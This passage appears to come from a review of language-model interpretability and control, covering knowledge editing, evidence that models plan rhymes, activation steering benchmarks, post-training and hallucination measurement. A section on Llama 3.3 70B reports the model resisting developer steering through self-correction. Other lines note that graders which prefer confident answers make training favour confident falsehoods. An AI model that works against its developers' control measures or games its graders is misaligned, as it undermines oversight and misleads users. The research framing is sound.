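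Prompts do not always override what a model has learned. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that the "Imagine that" prompt succeeds only 61 percent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Cohen and colleagues' comparison leaves out such failures because it covers only edits that succeeded. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes more elaborate prompts, which add examples that restate the new fact, examples that rephrase the question, and examples that state neighbouring facts that should stay the same.

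Including thousands of new facts in every prompt is impractical. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes an alternative that supplies the new information during generation, raises the probabilities of tokens that fit the new fact, and lowers those of tokens that fit the old one. Like constrained decoding, this changes the output without changing the model.

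### From understanding to control

Researchers often use edits to confirm a theory about where a model stores something. Hase and colleagues object that this proves little, because ROME works at almost every layer. Successful edits at layers 6 and 17 would seem to confirm conflicting theories about where the same fact is stored.

An interpretable component is not necessarily a good place to edit. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes transformers whose units are designed to be easy to understand. Edits had the fewest side effects at units that activated rarely and sharply. Units whose output corresponded to a recognizable token were, if anything, slightly worse places to edit.

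*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested whether localization is useful in practice, using mistakes by AI agents. In five families of models, it compared training all layers with training only those that causal analysis had identified. Localized training helped in some families but not in others. Before testing, the researchers wrote down two rules to predict where it would help, and both failed.

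Knowing the recall pathway gave Meng and colleagues a kind of control, because they could identify which component and which token to edit to change one answer. However, someone who edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome usually wants it to write and reason as if the tower were there. That requires changes to many other associations that nobody has located. Stating the new location in the prompt currently comes closer to achieving this, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

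## Whether models plan words in advance

Even a model trained only to predict the next token may need to prepare for later ones. For example, a line that ends in "rabbit" needs earlier words that lead there, and a model that writes from left to right cannot go back and change them. Researchers have therefore looked for activations that represent a later word before the model writes it, and tested whether the model uses them.

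### Reading future tokens from one activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much information about upcoming text a single activation contains. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York City". They copied the activation at "in" into the model as it processed an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model continued with "New York City". The method worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out this information. At the best layer, this version predicted later tokens with more than 48 percent accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a baseline that used only the statistics of adjacent tokens.

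A probe can sometimes predict a later token from a model's activations even if the model did not plan that token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning. Probes can also detect information that the model does not use.

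Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens from the activations of three large open models. In ordinary text, the probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guesses based on how common each token is.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

To find out whether a model uses information about later words, researchers need to trace how one feature influences another. The MLPs make this difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP using more interpretable parts. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its feature strengths z predict the MLP's output instead of reconstructing the input h:

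MLP(h) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder to build an attribution graph, which maps how the features active on one prompt lead to a particular output token. The method has five steps:

1. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, but keep the attention weights from the original run.
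2. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original.
3. Calculate how much each active feature directly raises or lowers each later feature and the output.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little, and group the remaining features by meaning.
5. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

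Holding the attention weights fixed makes the third step simple. If a feature has a strength of 2, and each unit of it raises another feature's input by 0.3, the connection between them has a weight of 0.6. But the graph then cannot show why attention moved information from one token to another. Nobody can interpret the error terms either.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, illustrate the method with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

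### The couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues then applied the method to poetry. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, and a transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had set out to show that the model does not plan ahead, and had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

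Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the second line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. An attribution graph for the word "like" in the original line suggests that the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable.

Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. Haiku then wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. The intervention affected the last word only when they applied it at the line-break token.

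In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with an inserted word 70 percent of the time. For example, after a line about the moon's gentle light, it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" inserted, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". This success rate measures how well Haiku can write towards a word someone else has chosen, not how often it plans unaided. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku does not always plan.

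The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the published cases are among those successes. Even on short prompts, it captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the couplet result into a general definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

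- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". If removing this representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the representation meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, because "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was.

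Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To answer "an accountant", the model must choose "an" before it writes the noun. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but the two smallest always wrote "a", even when the answer needed "an". The 4 billion parameter model did better, the 8 billion parameter model did better still, and only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

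The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the answer. In a similar task with "is" and "are", some could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Attribution graphs showed that features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Setting such features to zero made models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features' strength by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor strengthening the features had much effect when "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is the usual choice and requires no plan.

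The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing these features while holding all others fixed. This made the effects much weaker, so the "accountant" features must work partly through other features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this seems less plausible for "is 1" in the task with the dogs.

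This is a very short plan, since the article comes immediately before the noun. In a longer test, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent of them with an exact rhyme. It did little planning at the start of most second lines. Near the end of the line, features for an approaching line ending directed attention back to the first line's last word, which brought forward the sound needed for the rhyme.

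To test for forward planning, researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without this intervention, then had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the intervention had not led it to choose earlier words that set up the new rhyme better. Even large models therefore seldom planned far ahead, though some seemed to plan short phrases. For instance, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night".

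### Planning across model families

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, which studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of transcoders, they used steering vectors, which are added to activations during generation. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they subtracted the average activation for first lines ending in "-ing" from the average for those ending in "-ight", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

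Steering at the last word worked in all the models. Steering towards "-ight" changed one model's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change began well before the rhyme. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply the missing word. All the models produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance, so the words before the rhyme must have partly prepared for it. The researchers also steered models between answers that need "a" and answers that need "an", and the choice of article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and present even in models with 1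 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui asked whether the model stores the rhyme at the line break and uses it from there. Their probes could decode the upcoming rhyme at that position in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The signal grew with model size, and in the largest model of each family it was clearly stronger at the line break than at the first word of the second line.

They then replaced activations with those from a poem whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the activations at all layers.

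| Model | Replaced at the first line's last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Around layer 30, the position that controlled the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break. Replacing the line-break activation at the most effective single layer changed 63 percent of the rhymes. Replacing only the information that five attention heads carried from the last word to the line break changed 57 percent. These percentages are imprecise because the experiment used five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, but the contrast with the other models is large.

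### Why the studies disagree

The two studies agree on Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B. The studies' conclusions differ mainly because Maar and colleagues count steering at the last word of the prompt's line as evidence of planning. That word determines the required rhyme. A model with no plan could write most of its own line and only then use "fright" to choose a rhyme. Altering the activation at "fright" would still change the last word the model writes. Steering there therefore shows planning only if the earlier words in the model's line also change to suit the new rhyme.

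An effect at the line break is stronger evidence of planning, because a line break has no sound of its own and the model must have moved information there. But the lack of an effect does not rule out planning, because a model could attend to "fright" repeatedly as it generates the line and adjust each word accordingly.

The tests of backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the second line's wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect even slight preparation. However, it does not require a plan for the whole line, because "rain" is easy to guess after "sun and" even if the model chose those words only at the last moment. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for much of the effect of steering, and they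 mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with models that prepare the last few words before a rhyme.

Similarly, the two findings about articles are compatible. Maar and colleagues found that steering made the right article more frequent in all 23 models, while Hanna and Ameisen found that small models get the article wrong when unaided.

Whether a model plans can depend on the task. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found no planning when Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote the word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already influencing the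 output when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

Planning may also be easier when the prompt specifies how the sentence should end. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a model that can write a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". When the requested length was below 11 words, the model's sentences almost always matched it exactly. When the requested length was 24 words, the median error was less than four words.

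A transcoder could also miss a plan that the model has. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) examined this in small open models. When Jacopin added a feature for "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the next line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change as intended. Jacopin then tested for a plan without a transcoder, by replacing the whole activation at the line break, at every layer, with one from a poem that differed only in the preceding line's last word. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This makes a hidden plan at the line break unlikely in this model. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger, so Jacopin treats the finding as a possible limit on where such planning occurs, not as a refutation of the Haiku result.

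### Why next-token training can reward planning

As with "Morning" and "noon" in the flight reply, the loss on later tokens also shapes activations at earlier positions. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j and θᵢ for the weights as the model uses them at position i. The weights are the same everywhere, so the gradient that updates them is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j running from i to n

The terms with j greater than i measure how computation at one position affects the loss at later positions. They can strengthen a feature for "rabbit" at the line break even if that feature does not help predict the next token.

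Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways for an activation to become useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something for later tokens that does not help with the next one. In what they call breadcrumbs, the computation that helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, leaving out the gradient terms through which the loss at a later position would change the computation at an earlier one. These models can still read earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to make them more useful later.

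In an artificial task, some outputs were the sum of a complicated function applied to each of the previous ten inputs. A small transformer could solve it by computing the function for each input as it arrived and storing the result for later. With ordinary training, the model learned to do this. In one version of the task, its loss was 0.003, while the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

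On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 per token with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token a probability about 11 percent lower on geometric average. A model that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit from earlier activations therefore came from breadcrumbs. In experiments with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's results on even larger models.

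During training, the model is given "an" before "accountant" even when it fails to predict it. This teacher forcing may weaken the incentive for backward planning, as it does in the path-star task. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could create more pressure to plan. Nobody has yet isolated this effect in the rhyme experiments, but Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base models on measures of planning. Nainani and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B on programming tasks that the tuned version had solved. The base model also solved the tasks that needed no planning, but it did worse on the tasks that required it. It still formed plans, so post-training seems to have improved an ability the model had already learned from next-token prediction.

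## Steering by changing internal activations

The rhyme experiments changed a line of verse by adding a vector to the model's activations. The same technique, called activation steering, can push replies towards a topic, style or tone. It requires access to the model's internals, so it is worth using only if it gives better control than prompting or training the model.

### From examples to a steering vector

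The simplest steering vector is a difference in means. An engineer collects texts that have the desired property and texts that lack it, runs them through the model and averages the activations at one layer for each group:

w = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

During generation, the software replaces the activation at every token with

h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength. Anything equally common in both groups cancels out in the subtraction.

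Suppose a company wants warmer replies, and activations have only two coordinates, one for warmth and one for food. Two warm examples have activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two neutral ones have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so the difference is (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives w = (0.8, 0.6). Adding αw with α = 5 moves an activation of (1, 1) to (5, 4), the mean of the warm examples.

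This vector also encodes food, because the warm examples mentioned it more often. A steered reply about flights might start recommending restaurants. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of effect in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by building vectors for ten concepts from examples in which about 90 percent of the instructions came from one group of topics. The vectors pointed mostly towards that group, and the steering score fell by 46 percent.

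Their remedy also uses examples of other concepts. It computes

A = S − r·S̄

where S measures how widely the target concept's activations spread in each direction, S̄ is the average spread for the other concepts, and r sets how much the other concepts count. The method keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies in the directions where A is largest. In the example, if texts about other concepts vary widely in how much they mention food, the method drops that coordinate and turns (4, 3) into (4, 0). With the lopsided examples, its score fell by only 12 percent.

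### Clamping a feature

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregate and conquer* that Anthropic increased the activations related to the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude in 2024, and that Claude's replies then focused on the bridge.

Anthropic's method, clamping, holds one dictionary entry at a fixed strength α on every token and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If the entry has direction d and its current strength is z, the result is

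h′ = h + (α − z)d

With α = 10, clamping adds 10d where the entry is inactive but only 2d where its strength is already 8. An ordinary steering vector would add the same amount in both places.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from Gemma 2 9B. With an entry for alcohol clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. With an entry for China clamped, it was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and gave a guide to Beijing instead of answering the question.

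### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published labels of sparse autoencoder entries. For each concept, the methods that needed training data received 144 examples, half with the concept and half without.

The models then answered general instructions while each method tried to bring in the concept. Another language model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

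score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. The reply about "good evening" got 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, which gives 1.5 overall. The guide to Beijing got 0 for relevance, so its overall score is 0.

A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in existing text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the four layers.

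| Method | What it changes | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | activations, in a small learned subspace | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | weights, through a small trained addition | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, along one learned direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
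| Sparse autoencoder | activations | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | activations | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it also edits activations. Its score shows that editing activations can work fairly well, which suggests that the simpler methods are weak because of how they choose the edit.

The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst at steering, perhaps because later layers make little use of the direction it found. ReFT-r1 trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the example replies more probable, and it steered much better than the probe. Detection was fairly easy in this test, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

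Prompting gained the most from model size. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's score at the better of the two layers barely changed, from 0.633 to 0.630. A larger model follows instructions better, but its activations are not necessarily easier to steer.

### Strength and quality

Strong steering can make a word too likely in places where it doesn't belong. Suppose the software adds a steering vector w, multiplied by a strength α, after the last layer. Ignoring rescaling, each token's score then changes by α(u·w), where u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. If u·w is 0.4 higher for "wonderful" than for "fine", steering with α = 5 multiplies the odds of "wonderful" over "fine" by e², or about 7.4. With α = 10, the factor is e⁴, or about 55. The same change in scores applies at every position, including those where the sentence needs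 a different word, so strong steering damages the text. In practice, engineers usually steer at a middle layer, and the later layers make the effect harder to predict.

In AxBench, replies became less relevant as steering strength increased, with every steering method. The concept score generally kept rising with strength at later layers, but at earlier layers it rose and then fell.

People notice the same trade-off. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings of emotional tone from 190 people. Moderate steering reliably strengthened the intended emotion and kept the text comprehensible. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and very small for surprise.

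### Better labels for the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders may have scored low partly because of bad labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels they used tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore relabelled dictionary entries for Gemma 2 9B using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball".

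Their procedure has four steps:

1. For every post, measure the share of tokens on which each dictionary entry is active.
2. Match entries to tags. A good match is active in most posts with the tag and in few others.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and entries that score low on a measure of how directly they affect the output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of entry and tag.

They also chose a separate strength for each pair by generating replies at 20 strengths and having a language model rate them. On several forums, steering with these entries came close to AxBench's LoRA score. It still scored below prompting, which also improved with the new labels, probably because the labels were simpler. The steered replies expressed the concept almost as well as the prompted ones, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency.

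This success required a lot of supervision for a method whose main attraction is that it needs no labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used human tags to find the entries, and ratings of steered replies to tune the procedure. Their task was also easier than AxBench's, in which each method must produce a given concept. Their procedure keeps only the concepts for which the dictionary has a good entry, so a topic that a user wants may not be among the 50. The procedure also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

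Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in products than in research. If clamping an entry labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label probably describes what the entry does, not just an accidental pattern in one dataset.

### Imitating a prompt

A prompt also changes activations. To measure this change, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same reply through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction strongly changed the activations at some tokens and barely changed them at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

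Their method, PSR (prompt steering replacement), learns where to intervene:

h′ = h + α · max(0, h·v + b) · w

The vector v and the number b determine how strongly the method steers at each token. For example, the method adds nothing at a comma where h·v + b is −1, and adds 2αw at a word that sets the tone, where h·v + b is 2. Training adjusts v, b and w so that the steered activations match those the prompt produced.

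The best version intervenes at every layer. On the AxBench concepts for layer 20, it scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. It gained by expressing the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model the replies became noticeably less relevant. Heyman and Vandeputte compared replies of equal coherence in a test of personality traits such as sycophancy. The method clearly beat prompting on Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 to 71.6 out of 100), but only by about one point on two Llama models.

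Steering can also reinforce a prompt. Gemma 2 9B followed formatting instructions 85.7 percent of the time when they were in the prompt and at most 71.9 percent of the time with steering alone. With both, it followed them 93.1 percent of the time, with almost no loss of coherence. Steering alone is at a disadvantage in this test because one vector for "divide the reply into sections" cannot specify how many sections the user wants.

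### Broad properties and exact wording

How well steering works depends on how specific the request is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested requests at three levels of detail. For personality, one broad request was to express autonomy. A more specific one was to express it through self-directed choice, and the most specific required the term "self-authored". The table gives overall scores from 0 to 4 for the personality targets on Gemma 2 9B. The RePS method learns its vector from pairs of better and worse replies.

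| Target | Prompt with three examples | Difference in means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| Manner of expression | 3.27 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| Exact wording | 3.47 | 0.05 | 2.12 |

Difference in means also failed almost completely when the target was a specific enthusiastic word ("hooray") or a specific abbreviation. This is probably because such a word must appear once, in a suitable place, while the vector shifts the activations equally at every token. Constrained decoding can guarantee that the word appears, without changing the activations.

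Steering works better for tone and personality. Xenos and colleagues compared their method with a short instruction in the prompt. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B. Topics are scored from 0 to 2, and the other properties from 0 to 100.

| Property | Prompting | Difference in means | Xenos and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (AxBench) | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Personality | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
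| Emotion | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

Their method also beat prompting on personality and emotion in the two other models, though by only half a point on personality in Qwen3-8B. The comparison gave steering an advantage because the experimenters tuned its settings for each property and did not do the same for the prompt, so a better prompt might close some of the gap.

Steering may have a more lasting advantage over prompting in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues had Qwen3-8B keep to a topic for 20 turns while the user asked follow-up questions. The share of replies that were both on topic and fluent fell from 91 to 71 percent with an instruction in the system prompt, and from 93 to 80 percent with their steering method. Steering applies the vector at every token, whereas the instruction becomes a smaller part of the context as the conversation grows. With plain difference-in-means steering,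 the share fell from 36 to 10 percent as the model got stuck in repetition. The test covered only five topics.

### Side effects and differences between inputs

AxBench checks whether a reply is fluent and relevant, but steering towards a topic could also make a model worse at mathematics or more biased. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and averaged eleven measures of such side effects. No steering method beat prompting at expressing the concept without causing more side effects.

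Prompting is not better for every purpose. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, more than prompting did. A user who needs a very strong effect may accept the damage steering causes, and can use α to adjust the effect gradually. Very weak steering sometimes even improved unrelated abilities. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these improvements, so they probably came from an overlap between concepts.

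The side effects often grow when the input changes. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then tested the method in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives changes from the unsteered 2B model, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
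| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| PSR at all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The steered concept carries over well to other languages, but the replies answer the question less often. A developer who checked only for the concept would miss this.

Results also vary between prompts in the same language. Yang and colleagues cite *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) as evidence that steering is sensitive to the individual input and to the wording of the prompt. An average can hide this variation. If steering raised scores by three points on half the inputs and lowered them by one point on the other half, the mean would still rise by one point. One possible cause of the variation is that some properties, like the days of the week, do not correspond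 to a single direction.

### Resistance in a larger model

Most of these comparisons used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes worked against the steering. The researchers asked practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering the model towards an unrelated topic. In one reply, the model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability.

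Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8 percent of replies, compared with less than 1 percent for four smaller models. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Instructing it to stop and return to the question whenever it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8 percent. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss replies that returned to the question without saying so.

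The model seems to detect the error largely from the text it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic beginning, it tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases and nearly always succeeded. Under steering, it tried in only 2 to 3 percent of cases and succeeded in about half of those. Steering therefore made the error harder to detect and to repair. Self-correction is useful when a model has made a mistake, but it could also undo steering that a developer wants.

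### When steerability appears in training

A model may be able to express a property long before a steering vector can control it. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this on saved checkpoints of Crystal, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue, built vectors for six emotions and had ChatGPT rate the steered replies.

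The vector for anger had no noticeable effect until about 68 percent of the way through training, after which its effect rose sharply. Earlier checkpoints could write angry replies when prompted to. Fear also became steerable early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and were still hard to steer at the end of training.

She and colleagues suggest that a concept has to become linearly separable in the activations before steering can work. In early checkpoints, the vector for anger bore little relation to the activations for new examples of anger and other emotions. By the time steering worked, the two matched closely in the upper layers. However, the experiments used the same steering strength at every checkpoint. If the typical size of activations changed during training, that strength may have been too weak or too strong for some checkpoints, which would shift the point at which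 steering appears to start working.

The order in which emotions become steerable probably varies between models. Disgust was among the hardest emotions to steer in Crystal, but it showed the strongest effect in the study with human raters, which used a different model.

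## What deployed models show

Customers of most commercial models cannot steer the model's activations. The developer has already shaped the model's behaviour through post-training, and customers control it with a prompt and sometimes a setting for how long it reasons.

### Post-training as a means of control

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. It teaches a model to carry out a request, whereas a base model might follow the request with another one. The training examples contain only good responses, so the model gets no direct signal about which of its own responses are bad.

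Preference training supplies that signal. People compare two replies, A and B, and a second model learns to give each reply a score r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

A score difference of 2 means that about 88 percent of people prefer A. Reinforcement learning then raises the average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the training fully succeeds, the result is

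P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) · exp(r(reply)/β)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Take a model that insults 5 percent of the customers who complain. If insulting replies score one point lower than polite ones and β is 0.2, their odds fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The model then insults about one complainant in 2,800.

This formula has the same form as the one for constrained decoding, except that training builds the second factor into the weights and this factor never reaches zero. Post-training can therefore promote qualities that no program can check, such as tact, but it only makes bad replies rare, whereas a mask rules out a broken format. If the grader cannot tell a false answer from a true one, both get the same score and their relative odds stay the same. If the grader prefers confident answers, training makes confident falsehoods more common.

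Post-trained models follow simple, familiar instructions well. Gemma 4, for example, scores 98.7 percent on IFEval. IFBench tests whether models can also follow unfamiliar instructions. It uses 58 varied constraints from outside the usual range, all of which a program can check, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Another benchmark, AutomationBench-AA, applies the same idea to actions, using 657 tasks in simulated business software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a model earns credit for the objectives it completes but gets nothing for a task in which it violates a guardrail. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 78 percent, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 71 percent. The score combines skill with compliance with guardrails, so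 Argon may have lost some of the remaining 22 points by violating guardrails and some by leaving objectives unfinished.

Post-training can also make a model harder to misuse. OpenAI credits new safety training techniques with making GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two models differ in other ways. But a new version can be worse in some respects. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of software questions because it more often left out key facts.

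### How often models guess

A model that does not know an answer should say so, and a user can ask it to. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliably models do this. Its questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each has a short, exact answer. The model has no search tool, and the prompt asks for only the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

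Another language model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its guessing rate is 50 percent, although it got only 20 percent of the questions wrong.

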